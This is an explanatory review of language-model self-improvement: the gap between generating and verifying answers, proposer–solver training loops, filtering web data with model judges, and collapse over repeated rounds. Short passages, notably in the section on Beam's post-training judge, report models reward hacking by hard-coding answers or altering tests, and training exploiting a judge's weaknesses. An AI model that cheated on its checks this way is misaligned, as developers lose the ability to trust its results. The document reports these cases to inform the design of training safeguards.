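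Removing the generation noise instead would also give 0.56, because the formula treats the two sources alike. It does not require the model to judge better than it generates. The paper's advice to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator" has a separate, practical basis, since a verifier's noise is usually easier to reduce, for example with a program or a panel of judges. Halving the step size would also work in this example, with a right side of 0.53. For any positive ρ, some step size is small enough to satisfy the condition.

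The paper argues that when a model simply asks itself whether an answer is correct, both kinds of noise are equally large and the condition rarely holds at realistic step sizes, so expected progress is near zero or negative. It calls this the hallucination barrier. Formally, the barrier describes steps that are too large for the noise. The condition is only a sufficient one, so a loop that fails it may still improve.

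The assumptions are the larger problem. The derivation assumes that the bias is negligible and the two kinds of noise are unrelated. The argument about the barrier also assumes that ρ is close to 1. But the paper itself says that a model that fills both roles inherits the same noise, and the failures of closed loops are mostly systematic. The wrong majority answer to 37 × 48 was a bias of this kind, which more samples and smaller steps do not remove. The inequality explains how noise can make a loop with a basically sound judge fail, but it explains little about a loop whose judge is consistently wrong.

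The paper also proves that averaging a panel of M judges with independent errors divides the verification noise by M. Like Dash and colleagues' checklists, averaging does not reduce errors that the judges share.

The paper assumes, as a heuristic, that ρ falls over time as training exploits the judge's weaknesses, and that it falls faster when the updates are larger. Once ρ drops below a threshold set by the noise and the step size, the inequality no longer guarantees any gain. The paper's remedy is to refresh the judge with new human data, stronger teachers or richer checks. If the assumption about ρ is roughly right, the risk in the DeepSeek system was greatest in the last two iterations, after the expert scores had stopped.

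## Having the model write its own problems

A training loop needs new problems to keep improving the model, even if its verifier is exact. On a fixed set, the model eventually solves some problems every time and others never, and it learns nothing more from either. Researchers have therefore tried having the model write new problems as it improves.

In the usual arrangement, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. One model can play both roles, or two copies of a model can train separately. The difficulty is that a problem the model has just made up has no answer key.

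### Why the problems should be of middling difficulty

GRPO learns nothing from a group of 16 answers that all earn the same reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, this happens with probability p^16 + (1 − p)^16. The table also shows the effect of one round of the reweighting formula from the first section, with β = 1.

| Success rate before | Groups of 16 that give no signal | Success rate after one round |
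|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 85% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 19% | 23% |
| 50% | 0.003% | 73% |
| 90% | 19% | 96% |
| 99% | 85% | 99.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A round adds 23 points to a success rate of 50%, but less than 2 points to a rate of 1% or 99%.

### Running a program to get the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used Python to work out the answers. As proposer, their model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that adds the squares of the odd numbers in a list turns [1, 2, 3] into 10. The same model, as solver, then faces one of three tasks:

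- It sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- It sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it. The list [3, 1] would also be right here, because the check compares outputs.
- It sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

A new program enters the training pool only if it runs without error, uses no modules from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice.

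To score a problem, the solver attempts it eight times. The proposer earns 1 minus the success rate, or nothing if all eight attempts succeed or all fail. One success in eight therefore earns 0.875 and four earn 0.5, but a problem that the solver almost never gets right usually produces eight failures and earns nothing. On average, the reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time.

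Training started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. The training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, from 27.5% to 38.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, although every practice problem was about code. Alibaba's own fine-tuning of the same model, with more than a million examples, had reached 37.0%. Part of both gains may come from learning to finish and format answers, but the result is still impressive for training without human-written problems.

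The reward for difficulty contributed little of this. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, not the proposer, the overall score across mathematics and code fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. It fell further, to 43.8%, when they stopped showing the proposer earlier problems and asking it for different ones. These figures come from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

Python guarantees that the answer is right, but not that the problem is good. In one of the paper's examples, the model describes a demanding task about reconstructing a matrix from a jumbled list. But the program it writes uses only the length of the list, so any list of the same length is a correct answer.

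### Taking the answer from a vote

Most questions have no program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, took the solver's majority answer as the label instead. Their proposer and solver are separate copies of one model. The proposer writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and s is the winning answer's vote share. The proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 1/2| − penalty for near copies in the same batch

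The first part of the reward is 1 if five of the ten attempts agree and 0.2 if nine agree. After a few training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains for 15 steps on those where between three and seven attempts agreed. Then the cycle repeats.

Huang, Yu and colleagues justify the 50% target with a lower bound on the solver's potential to learn, p(1 − p)/2β², which is largest at p = 0.5. The potential itself may be largest elsewhere, but the target is reasonable. In the setting of the table above, the gain from one round is largest at about 38%.

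A vote is most reliable when many attempts agree, but both the reward and the filter steer training away from such questions. A badly worded question with two possible readings could split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward. In the first round, 79% of the labels matched GPT-4o's answers, falling to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder over these rounds, since the first round's solver scored 59% on its own round's questions and 47% on the third round's. In *Absolute Zero*, harder problems do not make the labels less accurate, because Python computes the output regardless of the solver's answers.

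The solver still improved at first. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to about 49%, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. With questions from an untrained proposer it reached only 45.0%, so training the proposer mattered more here than in *Absolute Zero*. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. They suggest model collapse instead, a loss of variety from training on the model's own output. They note that the small model peaked when 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one kept improving until only 49% were (taking the answers of Google's Gemini as correct). But the models declined after training on the next round's labels, of which 53% were right for the small model and 42% for the larger one. That roughly halves the difference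 between the models, and a small model may tolerate fewer wrong labels.

### How long each loop lasted

Zhao and colleagues trained for 500 steps and reported no decline. Their 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps on tests resembling its practice problems, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. The 4-billion-parameter solver in *R-Zero* peaked after 45 steps and had declined by step 60. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, and the studies also used different models, subjects and training methods.

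One detail suggests that the exact answers made a difference. In *Absolute Zero*, a single model both wrote and solved the problems throughout. When Huang, Yu and colleagues tried this, the score peaked after the first round, and the labels were less accurate in every round than with two separate models.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) examines the causes of collapse more directly by separating the gate, which decides which of the proposer's problems enter the training pool, from the reward the solver earns on admitted problems. It concludes that the gate, not the fine-tuning of the reward, is the "binding constraint" on stability. A result from *R-Zero* fits this conclusion: removing the filter lowered the average score on general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%.

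A gate alone is not enough. *Survive or Collapse* also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, the loop collapsed faster if the proposer had access to true answers. The paper's proposed explanation is that clean problems give the solver the shortest route to answers that agree without being right. A stable loop therefore seems to need both a gate on what enters the training set and a reward tied to an external check. *Absolute Zero* has both, while *R-Zero* has no external check and bases its gate on the solver's own agreement.

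Collapse may also be hard to detect early. When the researchers changed the gate in small steps, the measures they tracked during training diverged long before accuracy on validation problems fell. A developer who watches only validation scores could miss the early stage.

### Theorems as problems

This loop is strictest in formal mathematics. The proposer writes a statement in a formal language, the solver writes a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects it. If the proposer writes a false statement, such as 17 × 24 = 418, no proof will pass, so the solver's success rate is zero, the proposer gets no reward, and the statement never enters the training data as a theorem. Minimo, a 2024 system that Zhao and colleagues cite as a forerunner, worked this way, with one agent that wrote conjectures and another that tried to prove them.

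The checker does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving. For example, "1 + 1 = 2", "1 + 2 = 3" and so on are all new and true. Rewarding difficulty removes the easy ones, but a long sum can be difficult without being useful practice.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward the proposer directly for how useful a problem is for training the solver. Training on a problem pushes the solver's parameters in a direction called the gradient. The method compares this direction with the one that a reference set of problems would produce, and rewards the proposer more when the two agree. Because it recalculates both directions as the solver learns, a problem that is valuable early in training can become worthless later. The programming version still relies on people's work, because its reference set is a fixed collection of outside problems with known solutions. The Lean version uses no outside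 proofs as a reference.

The Lean experiments count how many of 3,323 target theorems the solver has proved so far. This is a sensible test of whether practice on invented statements carries over to theorems chosen in advance. But the researchers ran each method only once, so chance could explain modest differences between methods.

### One step with causal simulators

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) had models write the simulators that questions are about. Each simulator is a Python program in which variables depend on others. For example, a drug activates a blocker, which shrinks a tumour. Rerunning the program with one value changed can answer a what-if question, such as how large an untreated patient's tumour would have been with the drug. Real data can never contain that answer.

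Most of the training simulators used meaningless four-letter variable names to rule out answers from memory. The models wrote each simulator one variable at a time, because they made more mistakes when they wrote a large one in one go. Difficulty increased on a fixed schedule, with simulators of two, four, six and then eight variables, and the model that wrote them received no reward.

In the self-improvement experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 180 simulators, answered questions about them and trained on the answers that matched the simulator's output. It improved clearly on separate test simulators written by GPT-5, by about as much as it did when GPT-5 wrote the training simulators.

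Astorga and colleagues claim only "one-step bootstrapping". The improved model did not write new simulators for another round of training, and their results give some reason to expect little from one. GPT-5's simulators taught the model no more than its own did, so getting somewhat better at writing them would probably not help either. They say that the quality of the simulators' author does not yet seem to be the main limit, and that further gains will depend on the model's capacity, the variety of the simulators and how well training matches the test.

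### When the problems become alike

Once a proposer finds one kind of problem with the right difficulty, its reward gives it no incentive to look for others. If the solver correctly answers half of all multiplications with two carries, for example, the proposer can earn the full reward by writing only those problems until the solver masters them. This narrowing is separate from the loss of variety in a model's answers to a fixed set of problems, and it can happen even when every label is correct.

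*R-Zero* discourages repetition by penalising near copies. Without the penalty, the mathematics average after training was 3.3 points lower. The penalty compares only wording, and only within a batch, so a proposer could rephrase the same problem or repeat it in the next batch. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) compares structure instead. Its problems ask for the best value of some quantity under constraints, and it limits how many stored problems may share the same family, number of variables, number of constraints and choice between maximising and minimising.

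*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, needed still more outside direction. The proposer's problems lost their variety unless it was given the subject area, the number of tools or the format of the interaction. Even so, the paper reports that such loops often level off near the limit of the starting model's knowledge, when neither role can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Both roles start with the same knowledge, and a problem that neither can produce never enters the loop, so training can stall however good the verifier is.

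### What the rules of Go provide

Self-play is best known from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go without learning from human games. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* attributes this kind of success to the game's rules, which act as a noiseless verifier, and notes that open-ended tasks have no equivalent verifier.

The rules also solve two problems that the proposer–solver loops have to work around. AlphaZero plays against a version of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and the games stay close without any reward for difficulty. And because winning is the whole aim of the game, a player that wins more often is a better player. A Python program or a proof checker can verify a single answer just as exactly, but a solver that gets better at its own proposer's problems may not have become better at programming or mathematics. Researchers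 have to find that out with tests written by people.

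## Filtering web and synthetic data with model judges

Proposer–solver loops start from a model that developers have already trained. Developers also use model judges in that earlier training, to choose web pages for pre-training, check text written by other models, and catch cheating during reinforcement learning. Unlike the other two uses, choosing web pages can give the model information that no model had before, because people wrote the pages.

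### Grading a sample and copying the grades

Most pre-training text comes from web crawls, which contain many advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Grading all of it with a large model would cost too much, so developers have the large model grade a sample, train a small classifier to predict the grades, and run the classifier over everything.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents the method in detail. It starts from FineWeb, the 15 trillion tokens of text left after simpler rules removed duplicates and badly formatted pages from the public archive Common Crawl. Meta's Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 random pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding points criterion by criterion. The prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages. The researchers trained a simple regression on 410,000 of these grades,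 tested it on the other 50,000, and ran it over all of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU-hours. They kept pages that scored at least 3, about 9% of the data, or 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a looser version with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36%.

To isolate the effect of the filter, the researchers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 350 billion tokens, from each dataset. With the filtered set, called FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Part of the gain may reflect a match between the filter's criterion and the test, because the prompt asked for school knowledge and ARC tests it. *SmolLM2* (2025) supports this reading. It compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a dataset whose filter learned from instruction-following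 examples and popular posts on a forum for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM gave better results on two tests of common sense.

### Later filters

Other projects have used the same method with different judges and languages. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B grade 700,000 documents for a Portuguese model and trained small classifiers on the grades. *From Data to Device* (2026) did the same for German with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model trained on rejected text performed worst. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and accepted a batch of its labels only when they matched human labels more than 95% of the time. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested whether a filter trained on English works for 20 other languages.

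Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model with 501 billion parameters, gives the most detailed recent account. Removing near-duplicates cut the model's English web text from 101 trillion tokens to 47 trillion, and simple rules cut it to 15 trillion. A classifier trained on several hundred thousand keep-or-drop verdicts by a language model, which the report does not name, then cut it to 6.7 trillion.

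| Source | Judge | Criterion | Share kept | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Llama 3 70B | School-level educational value | 9% | MMLU 33% → 37%, ARC 46% → 57% |
| *Youtu-LLM* | DeepSeek-R1 | Subject and quality | 80% in a small test | Beat unfiltered text with half the training steps |
| *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* | Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | Educational value | 10% | Beat unfiltered text, even with a filter trained only on English |
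| Reflection AI | Unnamed model | Keep or drop | 45% of English text left by simpler rules | 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DCLM's filter |

The last figure means that a model trained on data selected by DCLM's filter would need 35% more compute to predict general web text equally well. It compares two filters, so it does not measure how much either improves on no filtering.

The best share of data to keep depends on the size of the training run. Reflection AI sorted its English text into twenty tiers of equal size and trained models of several sizes on different selections. The smallest model did best on the top three tiers and the largest on the top six. Reflection AI kept the top nine for Beam, which was much larger than any of these models. A strict filter leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it more often. Most of these studies use small models, so their results may favour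 stricter filters than are best for large ones.

### Text the judge could not have written

Song and colleagues' definition of the gap still applies to web filtering if the web takes the place of the generator. The gap is then the quality of the selected pages minus the quality of the web as a whole. Unlike a self-training filter, which can choose only among the model's own answers, a web filter can choose pages that no model would have produced.

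A judge that knows nothing about a particular water mill can still recognise a page that explains it clearly, and a model trained on that page can learn how the mill works. By a rough count, little of the information comes from the judge. A yes-or-no verdict that accepts 9% of pages carries about 0.4 bits on average, while a 500-token page carries 1,500 bits if the model's prediction loss is three bits per token (an illustrative figure).

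The small classifier that selected FineWeb-Edu cannot generate text, but training on the pages it chose raised another model's scores. The strong form of the claim, that a model must judge better than it produces, therefore has little meaning here. Two limits matter more. A judge of educational value does not check whether a page is true, so a well-written false page can pass. The supply of good pages is also finite. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens contained only 13.7 trillion distinct ones.

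### Whether the scores measure quality

A quality score predicts how useful a page will be in training, and the direct way to test that prediction is to train a model. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) therefore treats "quality" as a proxy for benchmark performance rather than a property of the document.

Agreement with human readers is a poor substitute for this test. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, compared several filters with human ratings of 499 documents. AskLLM agreed with people best, ranking a document they favoured above one they rejected 82% of the time. The best and worst of the simple classifiers both did so about 73% of the time. But a model trained on AskLLM's selection scored 28.5% on a combined benchmark, while models trained on the selections of several simple classifiers scored more than 31%.

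Reflection AI reports the reverse, that classifiers which agreed better with its quality judgements also produced better models. However, language models supplied the judgements in two of its three tests, and one of those two measured how well each classifier predicted the verdicts of the same judge that had trained Reflection AI's own classifier. The third test was a small set of hand-picked hard cases. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did little better than chance on them, but the data it selects clearly raises benchmark scores, so a classifier can evidently be useful without sharing another laboratory's idea of quality.

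Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how this can happen. They studied classifiers trained to tell a small trusted set, such as curated instructions, from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page x by

score(x) = probability of x in the trusted set / probability of x on the web

A page scores highly if it is common in the trusted set and rare on the web. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on ever smaller shares of the ranked text. Accuracy on easy science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. For most trusted sets, though, the models got better at predicting the trusted text at first and then got worse, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The filter helped mainly by removing typical bad web text, not by finding text like the trusted set.

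They also propose a stricter test of quality, in which a model trained on cleaner text should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text does. Documents with shuffled words mostly passed, since models trained on less shuffled text usually predicted more heavily shuffled text better. The classifier's scores failed. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such filters mainly align the training data with the benchmarks. The finding applies most directly to classifiers with a trusted set. FineWeb-Edu's classifier might behave differently because it learned from a model's grades.

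Some of the benchmark gains may also come from leaked test questions. In *Gaperon* (2025), researchers hid benchmark questions in a large set of web text and ranked the documents with several classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a model about 20 times as likely to be trained on a leaked question. The effect depends on how developers train the classifier, and Gaperon's own classifier showed little of it.

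### Style and variety

Classifiers trained on a model's grades also learn its bias toward certain styles. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a threshold of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the documents moved from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they tested.

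They trace much of the problem to the original judge. Three people graded each of 100 documents by the criteria Llama had used, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference is probably smaller for ordinary pages. A judge that overrates every page by the same amount does little harm, since a higher threshold corrects it. The style effect is more serious because it changes how pages rank.

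Filtering by one score also narrows the range of topics. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that models trained on quality-filtered web text predicted code less well than models trained on text selected for variety. Adding separately selected code to the filtered text gave the best overall results. *The FineWeb Datasets*, however, found that its filtered set covered programming languages better than the unfiltered one, so the loss on code seems to depend on the filter and the comparison. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, object to using a single score because it merges several kinds of quality. Their small models instead label each document on 18 properties,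 so a developer can select for technical depth without also selecting for a textbook tone.

### Text that models write

Developers also use models to write pre-training text, either from the model's own knowledge, for instance as a textbook, or by rewriting existing web pages. *BeyondWeb* (2025) calls rewriting the dominant approach of 2025 and says that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report "substantial use of and/or meaningful gains from" it, but this wording leaves unclear which of them reported gains.

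Rewriting keeps some of the advantage of web text, because a faithful rewrite carries the facts of the original page and the model supplies only the form. Text written from a model's own knowledge contains only information the model already had, though this can still be new to a smaller model trained on it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested both kinds of text. One of its rewriting prompts specifies clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia, and another specifies questions and answers.

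The style bias matters most here. *BeyondWeb* describes a method that enlarges the pool of good text by rewriting mediocre pages that a classifier would otherwise discard. The results of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz suggest that some of these pages would then pass because of their new style, regardless of their content. But the higher scores may be partly deserved, since *BeyondWeb* also reports that rewriting made pre-training more than three times faster in one study. Clear presentation seems to help a model learn, but the scores don't show how much of the increase reflects that benefit.

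*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) is a controlled study of rewriting that varies the prompt, the rewriting model, the source pages and the text mixed with the rewritten output. It uses the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. It does not vary whether a judge filters the rewritten text, so it does not isolate what filtering adds.

Beam's developers relied more heavily on checks. After pre-training, they trained the model on a mixture of 90% new data and 10% high-quality pre-training text. They built the new data from textbooks, papers, code repositories and technical forums, and had open models rewrite this material into problems, solutions and tutorials. Each candidate then went through one or more checks:

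- Program execution or calculation, where the answer allowed it.
- Comparison with a published answer or derivation.
- Agreement among several solutions or models.
- A model's verdict on accuracy, clarity and faithfulness to the source.

Reflection AI's pipeline accepted, repaired or discarded each candidate. For example, a terminal task had to fail when the solver did nothing and pass once the reference solution had run. Agreement among solutions is a weaker check. Where a programming problem had no tests, the company built them from cases on which several solutions agreed, then confirmed that trusted solutions passed and known wrong ones failed. This confirmation adds outside information that a vote among the solutions lacks. The company gives no acceptance rates for these checks.

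### A judge that can only take rewards away

For post-training, Beam's developers collected several million tasks with automatic checks and kept nearly one million of the hardest and best. They first used rejection sampling, in which an earlier version of their model attempted a subset of the tasks, and they used the filtered attempts as examples for fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning, with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

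Model judges helped to choose the programming tasks. One review asked whether the task description covered everything the tests required, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial solution could pass. The judge answered each question three times, and a single unfavourable answer removed the task. If the judge misses a real flaw 30% of the time, three independent readings would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of readings, the nine readings would discard 37% of sound tasks, a loss that a developer with millions of candidates can accept. Repetition does not help with a flaw that the judge never notices, so other agents tried to prove that tests were flawed by writing incomplete programs that passed them.

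During training, tests determined whether an attempt at a programming or terminal task had succeeded. A judge then checked the final code of successful attempts for cheating, such as hard-coded answers or altered tests, and could set the reward for correctness to zero. It could not reward an attempt that had failed the tests. This avoids the worst outcome in Dash and colleagues' experiments, where a judge that approved everything gave every response the full reward. If the cheating judge approved everything, the reward for correctness would depend on the tests alone, with their usual loopholes. The model found new ways to cheat as training went on, and the company updated the judge's instructions to catch them.

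Beam's score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 35% when the run was 79% complete to 41% at the end. This gain comes from the tests, the tasks and the judge together, so it does not measure the judge's contribution alone.

### Self-improvement or learning from another model

A model improves itself only if it supplies the judgement or the text, and most of these pipelines use other models for one or both. The judge for FineWeb-Edu had 70 billion parameters, while the test model had 1.71 billion. The Portuguese, German and Youtu models used judges from other companies. Their developers benefited from a stronger model's judgement, but this is little evidence of whether a model can choose better training text for an equally strong successor.

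Beam learned from people's web pages, text written by other companies' open models, its own earlier version, and its own attempts checked by tests, so we cannot tell from its rising scores how much it gained from itself.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) comes closer to self-improvement in pre-training. A finished model rewrites passages of pre-training text and judges a new model's continuations for quality, safety and factual accuracy. The argument is that the finished model has learned from its entire training set and can apply that knowledge to each document, so the new model gets a better training signal than its predecessor did. To test whether such gains compound, researchers would need to train a further generation, with the new model rewriting and judging for its successor and with size and compute held constant. None of the filtering comparisons above includes this further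 generation.

Outsiders usually cannot tell these cases apart in commercial models. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 used educational filters on datasets that are not public. Reflection AI is unusually open in publishing how much text remains after each web filter, but it describes its judges only as "internally configured" models. It also compared filters on models smaller than Beam, so even its own staff can only project the effect at full scale.

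*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that large companies routinely train smaller models on text from their biggest ones. It also cites Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained models on text from other developers' models. The article quotes guesses that data generation uses around 20% of AI companies' compute. If that is roughly right, the companies spend billions of dollars a year on data generation, yet they mostly don't disclose their judges, rejection rates or failed experiments.

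## What happens over many rounds

A filter that improves a model in the first round may not improve it in the second. In the example used to define the generation–verification gap, a generator answers correctly 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model learns to copy the accepted answers perfectly, one round raises its accuracy to 67%. The effect of the second round depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

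### Fresh errors and fixed errors

Suppose the verifier's mistakes are random and independent, so that every wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing in each round. The odds of a right answer then triple every round, and accuracy rises from 40% to 67%, 86%, and 95%, approaching 100%.

Now suppose the verifier has a fixed blind spot, like the one that let 308 pass as an answer to 17 × 24. The model answers 408 in 40% of attempts and 308 in 20%. The verifier accepts each of these answers 90% of the time and rejects everything else. It still accepts 18 of every 60 wrong answers, or 30%, so the first round again gives 67% accuracy, but accuracy stays there in every later round.

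Both cases follow from one formula. If an answer has probability p at the start and the verifier accepts it at a rate a, then after t rounds

share of the answer ∝ p × a^t

The answer with the highest acceptance rate eventually takes over, even if it was rare at first. The table applies the formula to four verifiers. The first column gives each verifier's acceptance rates for 408, 308 and the scattered wrong answers.

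| Acceptance rates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 30%, 30% | 40% | 67% | 86% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 90%, 70%, 10% | 40% | 67% | 76% | 81% | 96% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 40% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 80%, 100%, 0% | 40% | 62% | 56% | 51% | 18% |

Three of these verifiers produce the same 27-point gap in the first round but lead to very different final accuracies, so the first gap is a poor predictor of where a loop will stop. The result depends on whether the verifier prefers the right answer to the most convincing wrong one. The last verifier slightly prefers the wrong answer, 308. It still raises accuracy by 22 points at first, because it removes the scattered errors, but by the fifth round accuracy is back below 40%.

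The table assumes that the verifier never changes. In a closed loop, the verifier and the generator share parameters, so training can also improve or worsen the verifier's acceptance rates.

### Repeated rounds on mathematics problems

Song and colleagues ran such a loop on Qwen-1.5 base models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each round, the current model answered GSM8K questions and judged each answer with a written yes or no, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers it had accepted. They also tried a reinforcement-learning update. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at similar speeds for all four sizes. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds.

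The gap can be near zero because the verifier can no longer tell the remaining right answers from the wrong ones, or because the model gives the same answer on every attempt, which leaves the filter nothing to choose between. The second cause seems to explain why the loop stalled faster when the 7-billion-parameter model judged by the multiple-choice method, where the gap was close to zero after a single round. Written verdicts raised accuracy a little on most questions, whereas multiple-choice scores pushed the answers to individual questions towards all right or all wrong.

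The researchers then measured the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k. It rose from round to round for small k, so a single attempt was more likely to be right, but it fell for large k, which means the model had stopped solving some questions it used to solve occasionally. Song and colleagues suspected that the model could not recognise rare right answers and was settling on wrong ones instead.

They tested this by replacing the judge. Pass@k at large k did not fall when the answer key did the filtering, but it fell much as before when the stronger Qwen-1.5 72B did, because that model also approved some wrong answers. Repetition alone therefore did not cause the loss. The test covers only one generator and one set of problems, but it is the most direct evidence that the verifier's systematic errors cause the loss.

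Part of the first round's improvement came from formatting. The accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than their measured gap, and after that round they scored the same whether the answer format was marked leniently or strictly.

### A theory of the closing gap

If the gap shrinks predictably, a developer might be able to calculate where a loop will end. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so, describing self-training as a pursuit between two quantities. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of the model's ordinary answers. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for answers the model has selected. To select one, the model writes 16 answers, discards those it scores poorly, and keeps the one with the highest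 length-adjusted probability. The paper treats lower uncertainty as greater ability.

The gap G is U_s − U_v. It drives both quantities down, at different speeds:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, k sets how strongly the gap drives them, and b/k is a leftover gap too small to drive further progress. With α larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially and the solver ends at

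final U_s = initial U_s − α/(α − β) × (initial G − b/k)

Suppose b is zero. If training improves the answers but not the judging, β is also zero and the solver gains the initial gap. If the judging improves half as fast as the answers, the gap closes half as fast, so the solver gains twice the initial gap. This is consistent with the claim that progress stops when the judge's advantage runs out, but the total gain is larger than the initial gap whenever training also improves the judge.

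Sun and colleagues trained four small models, three Microsoft Phi models and Llama-3.2-3B, for ten passes over sets of mathematics, logic and programming problems. Exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties closely, accounting for more than 90% of the variation in the main experiments (R² above 0.9).

This is limited support because many training curves fall quickly and then level off, and an exponential with adjustable constants can fit most of them. The researchers suggest estimating the constants from the first few passes to forecast the end of training, but their reported fits use all ten. The theory also assumes, rather than shows, that the solver improves faster than the verifier, which is what closes the gap.

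The biggest limitation is that the curves describe how fast a model becomes certain, not whether its answers are correct. Certainty and accuracy usually moved together. But when Phi-3.5-mini trained on MATH, its accuracy fell after several passes while it kept growing more certain, and the exponential still fitted well. Sun and colleagues suggest that wrong answers with low uncertainty had misled the model. The same thing happens to the verifier in the table that slightly prefers 308.

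Another comparison used a 1-billion-parameter model at three stages of its development. The fitted solver speed, α, was 146 for the version with only ordinary pre-training and basic fine-tuning, and 16 for the version that had already gone through extra mathematics training and reinforcement learning. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that recent reasoning models gain little from checking their own answers, since less of the gap is left to exploit once a model's developers have used up much of it.

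### Loops without a verifier

Research on model collapse usually studies the case with no verifier. The simplest example is estimating a single number. Suppose the heights in a population have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a researcher measures 25 people to estimate the average. The estimate will typically be off by 10/√25, or 2 cm. The researcher then discards the measurements, generates 25 artificial heights around the estimate, and computes a new average from those. Each round adds another random error of about 2 cm. After ten rounds, the typical error is √(11 × 2²), or 6.6 cm. The error is never corrected because the researcher doesn't use the real heights after the first estimate.

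Repeated training can also harm language models and image generators, which are far more complicated. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that Shumailov and colleagues showed in a 2024 *Nature* paper that recursive training on unfiltered outputs shifts the distribution of a model's outputs and reduces their variety.

One remedy is to keep the old data. Yi and colleagues credit Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that accumulating data across rounds, instead of replacing it, can keep errors bounded. In the height example, if the researcher keeps the 25 measurements and adds 25 artificial heights in each round, each new batch has less influence because the pool grows. The new batch's error has a weight of one half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on, so the typical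 error never exceeds 2.6 cm. Keeping the data prevents the drift, but it doesn't make the estimate better than the one from the original measurements.

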